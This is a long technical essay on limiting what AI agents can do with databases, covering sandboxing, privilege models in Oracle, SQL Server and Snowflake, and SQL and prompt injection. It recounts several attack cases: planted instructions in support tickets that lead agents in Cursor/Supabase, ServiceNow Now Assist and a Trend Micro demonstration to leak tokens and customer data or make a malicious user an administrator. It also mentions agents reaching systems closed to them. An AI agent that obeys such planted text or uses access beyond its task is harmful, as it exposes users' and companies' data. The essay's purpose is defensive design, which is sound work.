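Unlike a stored procedure, which acts during the call, GitHub's write jobs act after the agent has stopped. The checks can therefore cover all the requests together, and a hijacked agent can't respond to a refusal by trying something else. But the agent also can't learn during its run whether a write worked. GitHub gives it temporary identifiers so that it can request a comment on an issue that doesn't exist yet. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a request can also wait for an earlier one and fail if that one fails. But the system doesn't undo writes that have already succeeded, so a group of requests can be left partly completed, which Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions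 rule out.

The shop could handle refunds this way. The agent would record a request during the conversation, and a separate program would check the day's requests and pay the refunds. The agent could tell a customer only that it had requested the refund, which most customers would probably accept. This approach would work badly for `get_order`, because the agent needs the answer straight away.

The worst agent can still obtain any write that the author allowed and the checks accept. According to the specification, an agent may produce text that looks legitimate but doesn't belong. Some permitted writes are also powerful, including one that can automatically merge a pull request into the code once it passes certain policy checks. If the author leaves out the list of writes, GitHub lets the agent create one issue by default.

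An author can also reopen the direct route. The compiler's strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent, but GitHub says in its FAQ that direct write permissions and custom jobs remain possible and "are separate trust boundaries". If an author uses them, the checks on requested writes no longer cover everything the agent can do.

### The isolation underneath

Read-only permission does little to restrict an agent that can find a more powerful token elsewhere on the machine, as the agent at PocketOS did. GitHub therefore puts several layers of isolation beneath the interface, and its *Security Architecture* describes what each one relies on.

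| Layer | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Keep the agent apart from the programs that hold credentials | No exploitable flaw in the hardware, the operating system's kernel or the container software |
| Firewall | Blocks connections to domains that aren't on a list | A trustworthy host machine and a sensible list |
| API proxy | Holds the credential for the AI model, so the agent never sees it | Other controls on use, since any code in the agent's container may be able to send requests through it |
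| MCP gateway | Starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials | Its own code, because it can start containers on the host |
| Configuration | Decides which container gets which token | The people who write it |

The firewall redirects web traffic below the level of the agent's own software, so the agent can't avoid it by changing its settings. GitHub's *Security Architecture* page for the firewall describes its limits. By default it reads only the domain name of an encrypted connection, so it can't distinguish a normal request to a permitted site from one that carries stolen data there. Anyone with full administrator rights on the host can also remove the firewall's rules.

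The firewall also doesn't restrict files, so a password on disk stays readable unless something else hides it. Agentic Workflows handles this separately by giving the agent a mostly read-only view of the machine's files and covering selected folders with empty ones. Each layer is meant to block one kind of route, so a builder who copies only the firewall leaves the others open.

Even with all the layers in place, the agent can still write to a working folder that a component with a GitHub token later uses. Misleading files there could point that component at the wrong copy of a repository. The specification addresses this by having the component consult the compiler's own record of where the copies are before it searches the folder, and check the target against the permitted repositories before it pushes any changes.

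A firewall can also leave some processes on a machine uncovered, though a reviewer who sees the word "firewall" in a design might assume it covers them all. GitHub's *Customize the firewall* warns that the firewall for its coding agent, Copilot, applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which is a shell.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached systems that should have been closed to them. A reviewer who works out a bound from a list of procedures assumes that the isolation around the agent holds. With capable agents, the reviewer needs to check that assumption as carefully as the procedures.

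The shop's support agent is easier to confine than GitHub's coding agent, which needs compilers, a shell and some internet access. The support agent needs only its three procedures and a connection to the model, so the shop can run it in a container with no shell, database password or payment key. A small server outside the container can hold a database login that can execute only those three procedures, and the network can block all other connections. If a developer later adds a fourth tool to that server by mistake, the database will still refuse the call, provided the shop has revoked PostgreSQL's default permission for everyone to execute the underlying procedure.

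## Deciding whose privileges a procedure runs with

The shop's agent now has a login that can only execute three procedures. When it calls `refund_order`, the database has to update the orders table, which the agent has no permission to update. The developer therefore has to choose whose permissions the database checks while the procedure runs.

### One refund procedure run both ways

Suppose an account called `refund_owner` owns the procedure `refund_order`, and the agent logs in as `shop_agent`. Whichever account's privileges the procedure runs with, the database first checks that `shop_agent` may execute it. The choice of account matters when the procedure accesses the orders table.

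With definer's rights, the database checks whether `refund_owner` may update the table, and the agent needs no permission on it. With invoker's rights, it checks whether `shop_agent` may, so the call fails until the shop gives the agent that permission. The agent can then also update the table directly, bypassing the procedure's $100 cap and its check for a returned parcel. Invoker's rights are the default in PostgreSQL, so a developer who wants definer's rights has to write `SECURITY DEFINER` in the function's definition.

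According to Oracle's *Invoker's Rights and Definer's Rights (AUTHID Property)*, when a session enters a definer's-rights procedure, the database stores the current user and their active roles (a role is a named bundle of privileges). It then makes the procedure's owner the current user and leaves only the role `PUBLIC` active. When the procedure ends, the database restores the original user and roles. Because the owner's roles are off, an administrator has to grant the owner each privilege directly. Entering an invoker's-rights procedure normally changes neither the current user nor the active roles.

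A procedure with definer's rights can let callers do one specific thing that their own privileges don't allow. In an example from Snowflake's *Understanding caller’s rights and owner’s rights stored procedures*, doctors may delete medical records and nurses may not. A doctor writes a procedure that deletes records more than seven days old, then lets nurses run it. The nurses can now delete those old records but not newer ones. Snowflake, a cloud database, calls definer's rights "owner's rights" and uses them by default. It calls the alternative "caller's rights".

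A flaw in a definer's-rights procedure can give the caller all of the procedure owner's privileges, which may extend to the whole database. Oracle therefore recommends keeping these procedures in a separate schema with very few privileges.

The shop's `refund_owner` needs to read orders, update the refunded amount and add rows to the refund log. If it has only those permissions, a flaw in `refund_order` wouldn't let anyone change prices or read staff records. The flaw could still let an attacker mark all 50,000 orders as refunded, because the procedure must be able to refund any order.

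### How Oracle came to offer both

Up to release 8.0, Oracle offered only definer's rights. O'Reilly's *Execution Authority Models* describes how a user without permission to delete from a table could still delete from it through stored code that had permission. Sometimes people wanted this, but it caused more trouble when the procedure built its SQL at run time. Oracle 8.1, from the late 1990s, added invoker's rights and let the programmer choose between the two.

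Oracle keeps definer's rights as the default "for backward compatibility", though its documentation describes invoker's rights as the preferred usage. Flaws in procedures owned by powerful accounts had shown the danger of definer's rights. Oracle's *Avoid Privilege Escalation* advises developers to use invoker's rights wherever possible, partly to reduce the damage from SQL injection, and to review the remaining definer's-rights code carefully.

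Oracle also recommends definer's rights for hiding tables behind procedures, but that advice suits a different kind of job. A reporting utility stored in an administrator's schema should be able to do no more than the person running it, whereas a refund procedure needs definer's rights because it has to do something its caller can't.

### When the caller is the powerful one

Invoker's rights instead put the caller at risk. While the procedure runs, its code can do everything the caller can do, so the caller has to trust whoever wrote it.

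Feuerstein (2017), in *Fine-Tune Privilege Management*, tells a story about a junior programmer who writes an invoker's-rights procedure that lists a person's tasks. Soon everyone in the company uses it. After a series of bad performance reviews, the programmer adds code that wrecks the manager's rating when the manager runs the procedure. The programmer has no permission on the reviews table, but the procedure compiles because Oracle doesn't check SQL built at run time until it runs. The added SQL then runs with the manager's privileges, and the manager sees only the usual list of tasks.

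Oracle 12c, released in 2013, added a check for this. Before running any code in an invoker's-rights procedure, the database confirms that the procedure's owner has INHERIT PRIVILEGES, a privilege that lets the owner use the caller's privileges. If the owner doesn't have it, the call fails. The manager can deny it to the programmer and still run procedures written by trusted colleagues.

By default, though, Oracle grants this privilege over each new user to `PUBLIC`, so the check blocks nobody until someone revokes that grant. After that, the user can't run other people's invoker's-rights procedures until an administrator grants the privilege to the owners they trust, and Oracle can't audit the calls that fail. Many administrators have probably left the default in place.

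The check also gives a trusted owner's procedure either all the caller's privileges or none. Snowflake's *Restricted caller's rights* describes a finer control, in which an administrator lists which of the caller's privileges a procedure may use. If a caller can read and insert rows but the list includes only reading, the procedure can't insert anything. It also can't grant privileges or create other procedures.

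### Attaching privileges to the code

Oracle 12c also introduced the ability to grant a role to a single procedure. In another of Feuerstein's examples, a human resources account owns a procedure that creates tables. Before 12c, the account needed permission to create tables, which let every other procedure it owned create them too. Now an administrator can grant the permission to that one procedure through a role, and the account cannot create tables directly.

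The shop could combine this with invoker's rights. It would give `refund_order` a role that can read orders, update the refunded amount and write to the log. While the procedure ran, it would have that role's privileges and the agent's own few, but not the owner's. The agent would still have no permission on the table outside the procedure.

SQL Server has three ways to let a procedure do what its caller has no permission to do. The oldest is ownership chaining, which let the test user Michelle insert a row into a table she had no permission to use. Chaining doesn't cover SQL built at run time, which still needs the caller's permissions. Sommarskog thinks this is a sensible limit, because too many developers write run-time SQL that is open to injection. If chaining covered it, an attacker could use one vulnerable procedure to reach every table in the database.

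Chaining can let people who write procedures get around the limits on their own permissions. In Sommarskog's example, developers may read production data but not change it, and they write report procedures in a schema called `Reports`. The database's owner also owns that schema, and so automatically owns every procedure in it. If an administrator lets the developers run what they write, they can write a procedure that updates any table, and SQL Server won't check whether they have permission to update it. Making the developers' role the owner of the schema breaks the chain and prevents this. A company that lets a coding agent write report procedures should likewise make the agent's role the owner of the schema.

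SQL Server 2005 added the other two ways. One is the EXECUTE AS clause, which sets the account a procedure runs as. Microsoft's *EXECUTE AS Clause (Transact-SQL)* lists the choices: the caller (the default), the person who created or last altered the procedure, its owner, or a named user. The database checks that the caller may execute the procedure, then checks all other permissions against the chosen account, except where an ownership chain makes that unnecessary. Microsoft advises choosing the least privileged account that will do the job.

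EXECUTE AS can put the wrong name in the records, because the database treats the chosen account as the current user. If the procedure ran as a named user, the column that recorded Michelle's name would record that user's name instead. The shop could similarly lose track of whether the agent or a staff member had issued a refund, unless the procedure also recorded the original login.

Signing the procedure avoids this problem. An administrator creates a certificate, signs the procedure with it, creates a database user from the certificate and grants that user the extra permissions. Nobody can impersonate this user. While the signed procedure runs, SQL Server adds the certificate user's permissions to the caller's, and an administrator can still trace the original caller, as Microsoft's *Tutorial* points out.

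Sommarskog signs a procedure deliberately left open to injection and gives its certificate permission to read one table. An attacker could read more of that table than intended, but no other tables. He also shows that explicitly denying the caller access (DENY) overrides the certificate's permissions, but has no effect on an ownership chain because SQL Server doesn't check permissions there.

When anyone changes a signed procedure, SQL Server removes the signature, and the procedure loses the extra permissions the signature gave it. This helps enforce Clark and Wilson's separation between writing a procedure and certifying it. If `refund_order` needed a signature for its permissions and only the reviewer had the key, a developer's edit would make refunds fail until the reviewer read the new version and signed it.

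The table compares how much privilege each method leaves inside the procedure.

| Method | What the fixed statements can use | What SQL built at run time can use |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, definer's rights | Privileges that the owner holds directly | The same |
| Oracle, invoker's rights | All the caller's privileges | The same |
| Oracle, invoker's rights with a role attached | The caller's privileges and the role's | The same |
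| Snowflake, restricted caller's rights | The caller's privileges that an administrator has allowed | The same |
| SQL Server, ownership chaining | The caller's privileges, plus access to data with the same owner | The caller's privileges |
| SQL Server, EXECUTE AS | The chosen account's privileges, plus any ownership chain | The chosen account's privileges |
| SQL Server, signed procedure | The caller's and the certificate user's privileges, plus any ownership chain | The caller's and the certificate user's privileges |

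The last column matters most if the procedure has an injection flaw. When the caller is an agent with no table permissions, a role or certificate with one narrow permission leaves an attacker very little to steal. Ownership chaining leaves even less, but with ownership chaining a procedure that builds SQL at run time won't work for that agent.

In Snowflake, a caller's-rights procedure behaves as an owner's-rights procedure if an owner's-rights procedure calls it, directly or through others. A reviewer who approves a helper because it uses only the caller's rights must therefore also check what else calls it. SQL Server, by contrast, drops the permissions a signed procedure gets from its certificate when that procedure calls another user-defined procedure.

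### Tools that run on somebody else's account

An agent's tool also needs an account to reach a database or service. Some builders use a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person, and others use their own account. In both cases the tool resembles a definer's-rights procedure, because everyone who talks to the agent can use that account's access through the tool. A tool that uses the signed-in user's account resembles an invoker's-rights procedure.

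Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code product for building agents, offers both and calls the builder the maker. Microsoft (2026) warns that when an agent uses the maker's credentials, every user inherits the maker's permissions. This can easily be worse than a definer's-rights procedure, because the shop can limit `refund_owner` to a few permissions but can't do the same to a support manager's personal account, which the manager needs for work.

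Microsoft describes the user's credentials as the default for tools, and a security scan warns makers who change the setting. However, Microsoft notes in the same post that some tools default to the maker's credentials, so a reviewer should check each tool. Microsoft allows both kinds unless an administrator forbids maker credentials, which switches every tool in the affected agents to the user's credentials at once. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because no user is there to sign in.

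A service account is sometimes the only workable choice. If the shop pays the day's refunds overnight, no customer is present, so the program needs its own account. Microsoft also accepts the author's credentials for low-risk lookups, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postcode.

In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an agent can leak private data when its account is too powerful (summarised in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases, and its customers often rely on row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may see. In the demonstration, a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to list recent support tickets. Cursor was connected to the database through the `service_role` role, which bypasses all those rules. An outsider had planted instructions in one ticket. Cursor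 followed them, read a private table of access tokens and copied its contents into the ticket's messages, where the outsider could see them.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported such a leak and that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security. It also concedes that the server was running with higher privileges in this case. The row-level security rules were in force but didn't apply to the role the agent was using.

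Supabase had added warnings to query results telling the model not to follow any instructions the results contained, and found that this reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, but the agent could still have read them. Supabase now advises against connecting agents to production data at all. Its planned changes included access tokens with narrower permissions and a server that would use the database's existing row-level rules.

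### Tools that run on the signed-in user's account

In *AI Agents Security*, the software developer Ayende proposes treating an agent as an outsider with exactly the access of the user it represents. An online shop's agent acting for a customer could read that customer's invoices and the product catalogue. If the customer persuades the agent to try looking up a neighbour's orders, the lookup fails, just as it should if the customer edits the account number in a web address, so the shop doesn't have to rely on the model to detect the trick.

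Several database products now support this. Oracle AI Database 26ai can check each SQL operation against the identity of the person who made the request. Oracle's *Deep Data Security* justifies this by noting that agents often connect through highly privileged service accounts, which amplifies the effect of prompt injection and plain mistakes. According to Oracle, an MCP server can forward the user's sign-in token to the database along with its own. If a hijacked model then requests a whole table, the database returns only what that user may see.

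According to Databricks' *Deploy an agent using on-behalf-of-user authorization*, the data platform narrows the user's access further by giving the agent a token that works only for interfaces declared in advance. Like Snowflake's restricted caller's rights, this lets the agent use only part of the user's access. A hijacked reporting agent couldn't use the token to call an interface its builder hadn't declared.

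The shop can't run `refund_order` on the customer's rights alone, because customers aren't allowed to refund themselves. The procedure can instead run with `refund_owner`'s privileges but reject any order that doesn't belong to the signed-in customer, as long as the shop's server supplies the customer's identity and the model can't change it. If customers have two refundable orders each on average, a hijacked agent could then pay out about $120 in a typical conversation, whereas before it could have paid out the whole $3 million. According to Microsoft, Databricks also lets builders combine the two kinds of access in one agent.

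### Why the user's credentials don't contain a hijacked agent

In the Supabase demonstration, giving the agent the developer's own account might not have helped, since a developer can often read the table of tokens too. Running an agent with the user's credentials prevents the user from getting more access through it, but someone else can still use the agent to misuse the access the user already has.

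The security company AppOmni demonstrated this on Now Assist, the AI agents of the business software company ServiceNow. An AppOmni researcher created a user who could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and planted instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent called in a second agent that could edit records. Together they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own. In other tests, the researcher got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

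By default, these agents ran with the privileges of whoever had started the conversation. The administrator was entitled to read and edit both tickets, so no permission check failed. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to describe the risk.

The administrator was in much the same position as Feuerstein's manager. The attacker couldn't write a procedure for the administrator to run, but could submit a ticket that the administrator's agent would read. Oracle can check who owns a procedure before running it with the caller's privileges. Checking who is behind an agent's request is much harder, because any text the model has read may have influenced the request, and the database receives only a request in the administrator's name.

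AppOmni recommends having a person approve each use of a powerful tool, and putting agents into separate teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't enlist one that edits records. Separate teams limit a hijacking to the tools in the hijacked agent's team, but don't prevent it.

Readers raised a similar objection in the comments on Ayende's post. One pointed out that another customer's review can hijack an agent that reads it, and the agent can then act on the user's behalf. Ayende largely agreed, but distinguished a risk to the user from a risk to the system. A caller who tricks a grandmother into sending money harms her but doesn't threaten the bank, whereas tricking a teller is far more serious. Another reader worried about users who are more like the teller, such as bank staff, human resources departments and developers with access to production systems.

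The distinction is useful, but small risks to users can add up. Suppose the shop let its agent read reviews and place orders, and a planted review came up in 5% of the 1,000 daily conversations. If the agent followed the review every time and ordered a $60 item, 50 customers a day would receive unwanted goods worth $3,000 in total, even though each order was within that customer's rights.

For staff, the shop should combine the user's credentials with narrow procedures. A hijacked agent should then be able to do only what both the staff member's permissions and the agent's tools allow. If a trainee who may only look up orders is signed in, the trainee's permissions already rule out refunds. A manager may refund any order, so when a manager is signed in, only the limits in the tools protect the $3 million.

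## Keeping parameter values from being run as code

The limits in the shop's tools protect the $3 million only if the database runs the statements the developer wrote. If a procedure pastes a parameter into the text of a statement, whoever supplies the parameter can change the statement. Putting a query inside a stored procedure doesn't prevent this by itself.

### When a procedure builds its own SQL

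Suppose the shop adds a procedure for the agent its staff use, `find_orders(product_name, sort_by)`, which lists the orders for one product. The developer could write most of it as a fixed statement with a placeholder for the product name. The database would treat any value in that placeholder as a product name, even if it looked like code.

The sorting is harder, because a bound parameter can't supply a column name. The developer might therefore have the procedure build a SQL statement by joining pieces of text, including both parameters, and then run it. The database parses the whole string with no record of which characters came from the caller, so any SQL in the "product name" can run as part of the statement.

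The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, rates stored procedures as equal to parameterised queries as long as they don't build SQL unsafely in this way. It advises auditors to search SQL Server procedures for the commands that run text as SQL. An older OWASP wiki page shows an unsafe procedure that a reviewer could easily miss. It runs its query through `sp_executesql`, a SQL Server feature that accepts bound parameters, but this doesn't help because the developer has already pasted the user name into the query text.

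Stored procedures can make a break-in worse. According to the cheat sheet, some companies assign only three standard SQL Server roles, for reading, writing and owning a database. The reading and writing roles don't include permission to run procedures, so these companies run their web applications as the owner. An attacker who breaks into the application then controls the whole database. Granting the application EXECUTE permission on individual procedures avoids this.

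### What counts as an injection

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gives the first formal definition of these attacks. It treats a web application as a function *P* that takes inputs *i*₁, …, *i*ₙ, may filter them, and joins them with constant text to make a query *q* = *P*(*i*₁, …, *i*ₙ). The definition depends on how the database parses *q*.

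Their example is an online store that lists a customer's saved credit cards. The customer enters the name John and picks card type 2, which produces this query:

```sql
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The database parses the condition after WHERE into a tree, shown here in simplified form:

```
AND
├── comparison
│   ├── column: uname
│   ├── =
│   └── text: John        (first input)
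└── comparison
    ├── column: cardtype
    ├── =
    └── number: 2         (second input)
```

Su and Wassermann call an input a valid syntactic form if it exactly fills one node of the query's parse tree and the programmer permits that kind of node. A query is an attack if it parses and at least one of its inputs, after filtering, is not a valid syntactic form. They don't count queries that fail to parse, since the database would reject them anyway.

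If someone sent a number followed by an extra condition as the card type, the input would spread over several branches, and no single node would contain exactly that input. To prevent such attacks, the store's code doubled every quotation mark so that nobody could end a piece of text early. That didn't protect the card type, because numbers in SQL don't need quotation marks. Banning quotation marks wouldn't protect it either, and would also reject names like O'Brian.

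The programmer usually permits only plain values, but some applications need more. The bug tracker Bugzilla lets people save search conditions, so the programmer has to permit whole conditions, including one that matches every bug, which is treated as a very broad search.

Su and Wassermann built a checker, SQLCHECK, that marks where each input begins and ends and parses the query before the database receives it. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. For each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, usually taking about 3 milliseconds per query. The attacks came from a collection made by other researchers and were not designed to defeat SQLCHECK.

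The definition covers only the structure of a query. A query with card type 3 has the same tree as one with card type 2, so a caller who picks a valid but wrong value hasn't injected anything.

### The Oracle flaws of 2004

An injection flaw is most dangerous in a procedure that runs with a powerful owner's privileges. The standard example is CVE-2004-1370, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. *Oracle multiple PL/SQL injection vulnerabilities* (Litchfield, 2004) named six vulnerable procedures that Oracle supplied with its 9i and 10g software. They belonged to the built-in accounts SYS, WKSYS and CTXSYS. All six ran with definer's rights, so any SQL that an attacker injected ran with the owner's privileges.

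Litchfield reported that an attacker could use each flaw to become a database administrator, and that some attackers wouldn't need a user name and password because they could get in through Oracle's application server. According to the catalogue entry, as Tenable reproduces it, remote attackers could run any SQL command and gain privileges.

Invoker's rights or a less privileged owner would have limited the damage. Litchfield notes that CTXSYS was an administrator in 9i but not in 10g, so exploiting the flaw in its procedure should have given an attacker fewer privileges in 10g.

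Oracle patched the flaws in Security Alert #68. The CERT Coordination Center's *Oracle Database Server contains several vulnerabilities* (2004) drew attention to the alert on 1 September, nearly four months before Litchfield published the procedures' names. Administrators had little other information in the meantime. US-CERT's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Oracle Products* called the impacts "unclear" and told them to apply the patch.

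### Binding values and listing names

The simplest repair is to write the whole statement in advance and leave gaps only for values. If part of the structure has to vary, as in `find_orders`, the procedure can bind the values and take the names from a list the developer wrote:

```sql
sort_column := CASE sort_by
                 WHEN 'date'   THEN 'placed_on'
                 WHEN 'amount' THEN 'total'
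               END;

IF sort_column IS NULL THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'unknown sort order';
END IF;

RETURN QUERY EXECUTE
  'SELECT order_id, placed_on, total FROM orders
   WHERE product = $1 ORDER BY ' || sort_column
  USING product_name;
```

The database parses the statement with the placeholder `$1` in it, then substitutes the product name as a value. In Su and Wassermann's terms, the product name always fills exactly one node. The procedure does paste `sort_column` into the statement's text, but that variable can hold only `placed_on` or `total`, so the caller's own words never become part of the statement.

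OWASP recommends this kind of list for column names. It suggests that the caller set the sort order by supplying true or false, and that the code then pick the keyword for ascending or descending. It regards letting callers choose table names as a sign of poor design. A shared function that accepts every table in the database is a particularly bad idea, because a valid table name may end up in a query not meant for that table. Each query should have its own short list of allowed tables.

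An article on SQLServerCentral recommends also quoting the name with a built-in function, so that the database reads it as a single name. This is sensible as a second layer, but OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping (altering special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary text) as the only protection. The escaping rules differ between databases, and a developer has to apply the right ones every time.

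Approved command-line programs carry a similar risk, because their options can make them do more than the builder intended.

### Bound and template parameters in agent tools

A developer who writes a tool for Google's MCP Toolbox faces the same choice. The Toolbox passes basic parameters to the database as bound values, but it pastes template parameters into the statement before preparing it. Template parameters let one tool work on several tables or columns, but they also make the tool prone to injection.

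To reduce the risk, Google recommends always setting `allowedValues`, which restricts a template parameter to listed values or to a pattern. As an alternative for text, it offers `escape`, which puts quotation marks or similar delimiters around a name.

These options affect the bound very differently. Suppose a tool reads columns from the shop's orders table. If `escape` works properly, the agent can supply only a column name, but it can be any column, including the one for home addresses. If `allowedValues` lists only the order number and the date, the agent can't read addresses. A loose pattern could also match the address column, so a plain list is better.

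Google's example uses `escape` for the column names but neither option for the table name. A developer who copies it without adding a list gets a tool that pastes any text the agent supplies where the table name goes. A shop that needed to search only three tables could write three fixed tools instead. The model would have more tool descriptions to read, and the developer would have more statements to maintain, but there would be no template parameters to check.

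### Injection in MCP database servers

An MCP server has to do this checking itself, whichever model it was built for. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that any program able to reach a server can call it, with or without an AI assistant, and that the server can have the same flaws as any other web interface.

Two reference servers from Anthropic had such flaws. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes the flaw in the server for SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application. The server pasted its input directly into SQL, so an attacker could add statements and steal or change data. Anthropic had labelled the code a reference, not meant for production, and archived it on 29 May 2025. By then people had copied it more than 5,000 times. When Trend Micro reported the flaw in June, Anthropic replied that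 archived code was out of scope and planned no patch.

Trend Micro therefore told developers to repair their own copies by using placeholders, listing the permitted table names and rejecting calls that contain several statements. Its quick patch still lets the model write the SQL statement and send the values separately, so a value is protected only if the model puts it in the separate field. A developer who wants to guarantee that protection has to write the statements too.

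The other server, for PostgreSQL, was supposed to let an agent run any query that only read data, so it ran each one in a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the server accepted several statements in one string, so a caller could leave the transaction and then change or delete data.

Su and Wassermann's definition can cover this case too. If the programmer permits one whole statement as input, a string of several statements counts as an injection because it doesn't fill that one node. But any single statement does fill it, so the definition doesn't rule out a harmful query that the login is allowed to run. Microsoft calls model-written SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age" because, when the model writes the entire statement, there is no trusted structure for its input to change.

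The fix for the PostgreSQL server was to send each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one statement, and to close the connection afterwards. Several users may share a connection, so if it stayed open, one caller could change a setting, such as the time limit on queries, and disrupt the next caller's work. A login with few permissions would block the unauthorised changes to data but not this disruption, so Datadog recommends using one as well as the fix.

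The fix was slow to reach users. A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it again in April 2025 and included a patch. The software company Zed Industries released a fixed copy that month. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May 2025 but hadn't published a corrected package when Datadog's article appeared in August. People were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week.

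Similar flaws still appeared in 2026. According to Rapid7, an Amazon server for PostgreSQL checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so crafted SQL in user-submitted content could change data despite the read-only limit. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted applies here, because SQL has too many ways to change data for anyone to be sure of listing them all.

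Amazon fixed the flaw in version 1.1.7. AWS, its cloud division, says the strongest control is a dedicated database role with only the privileges the server needs, because its limits apply whatever SQL arrives. A 2025 advisory on another MCP database server, listed by OSV, recommends refusing chained queries and giving the server explicit, fine-grained permissions. The shop's agent already has a login that can only execute its procedures, so a mistake in the server's checks wouldn't give it direct access to the orders table.

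### Free text that another model reads

Binding protects the database, but not a model that later reads what the database stored. When the agent calls `send_message(order_id, text)`, the procedure can bind the text correctly and save a copy. If another agent summarises the day's messages for staff the next morning, the text becomes part of that agent's prompt, and the agent may follow any instruction it contains.

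Trend Micro's demonstration used both kinds of injection. An attacker submitted a support ticket that exploited the SQL flaw to create a second ticket containing instructions. The second ticket was already marked "open", so it bypassed a safety check on pending tickets. A support agent later read it and emailed customer data to the attacker. Fixing the SQL flaw would have prevented the bypass, but a company whose agent reads every new ticket without a safety check would be exposed even without the flaw.

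Natural language has no counterpart to a bound parameter. A builder can put markers around the untrusted parts of a prompt, but according to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), untrusted text can imitate trusted text anyway. David C says such markers can still make attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

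Prompt injection is also hard to define from the text alone. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour on the same task without an injection. That is a reasonable definition, but it doesn't give builders a check like SQLCHECK, which can parse a single query and immediately decide whether to block it.

Some harmful text contains no instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a research paper that calls itself the best work in its field and so gets an AI reviewer to rate it too highly. The reviewer has to read the paper to review it, so nobody can hide that text from it. A customer could influence the shop's agent in the same way by writing a very sad delivery note.

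The closest thing to a bound parameter is probably the dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. One model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answer, such as an email address, in a variable. A second model can pass the variable to tools by name but never receives its contents. Ordinary software fills in the contents when the tool runs.

This prevents instructions in the text from controlling the model with the tools, but it doesn't make the text itself safe. An injection could still change the content of an email the agent sends, and if another model reads that email, the same risk arises there. The pattern also doesn't work when the second model needs to know what is in the text to choose what to do.

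### Replacing free text with numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the second model learn something about the text, but only as whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence written by an attacker. They built three agents both with and without this protection:

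- A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance.
- A calendar agent received the other person's proposed meeting times as choices from a list of time slots.
- A bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines, but not the bug report.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that worked, unprotected | Attacks that worked, protected |
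|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction barely reduced performance where numbers or time slots could express what the agent needed. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, because people explain bugs in words. That agent ran on GPT-5.2 and the other two agents ran on the older GPT-4o, so the losses aren't strictly comparable. Designing the right fields also took a lot of testing.

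Lists of numbers need a length limit. One choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, and *n* choices carry at most *n* log₂ *k*. A choice from eight options carries at most 3 bits, which is far too little for an instruction. A list of 100 numbers from 0 to 26 can carry about 475 bits, enough to spell out 100 letters and spaces, which a model might decode. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of every list.

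In the shopping and calendar agents, somebody had to decide in advance what information the second model would need. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes this more flexible for agents that browse websites. Its software replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. When the agent needs information about a hidden part, it sends a question to a separate model and specifies the type of answer, either one of Jacob and colleagues' types or a date.

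On ten purpose-built websites, the protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On the software site GitLab, they failed at tasks that required reading text, such as saying what feature someone had requested. When the researchers let a person approve pieces of text for the agents to read, they did as well as the unprotected ones, but this approach relies on the person spotting malicious instructions.

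The guarantee also relies on correct labels. Marking the untrusted parts by hand took 15 to 30 rules per website. When a model wrote the rules instead, it missed none of the untrusted groups on Reddit but missed about a tenth of them on GitLab, and an agent would have read those.

Both designs can still produce false answers. An attacker might get the reading model to report a minor problem as critical or pick out the wrong item, and the agent would then act on that answer. Taking the median of many reviews, as the shopping agent did, limits what one dishonest reviewer can achieve, but it doesn't help when there is only one note to read.

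Length limits are easier to add but give much less protection. A ten-word instruction takes about 60 characters, and a customer needs more than that to describe a damaged parcel, so a limit short enough to block instructions would also block most complaints.

| Form of the text | What an attacker can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Number or date within a range | Supply a false value | Anything that needs words |
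| Choice from a list | Cause the wrong choice | Cases that nobody listed |
| Short free text | Include a short instruction | Detailed explanations |
| Free text that a person approves | Get an instruction past the person | Staff or user time |

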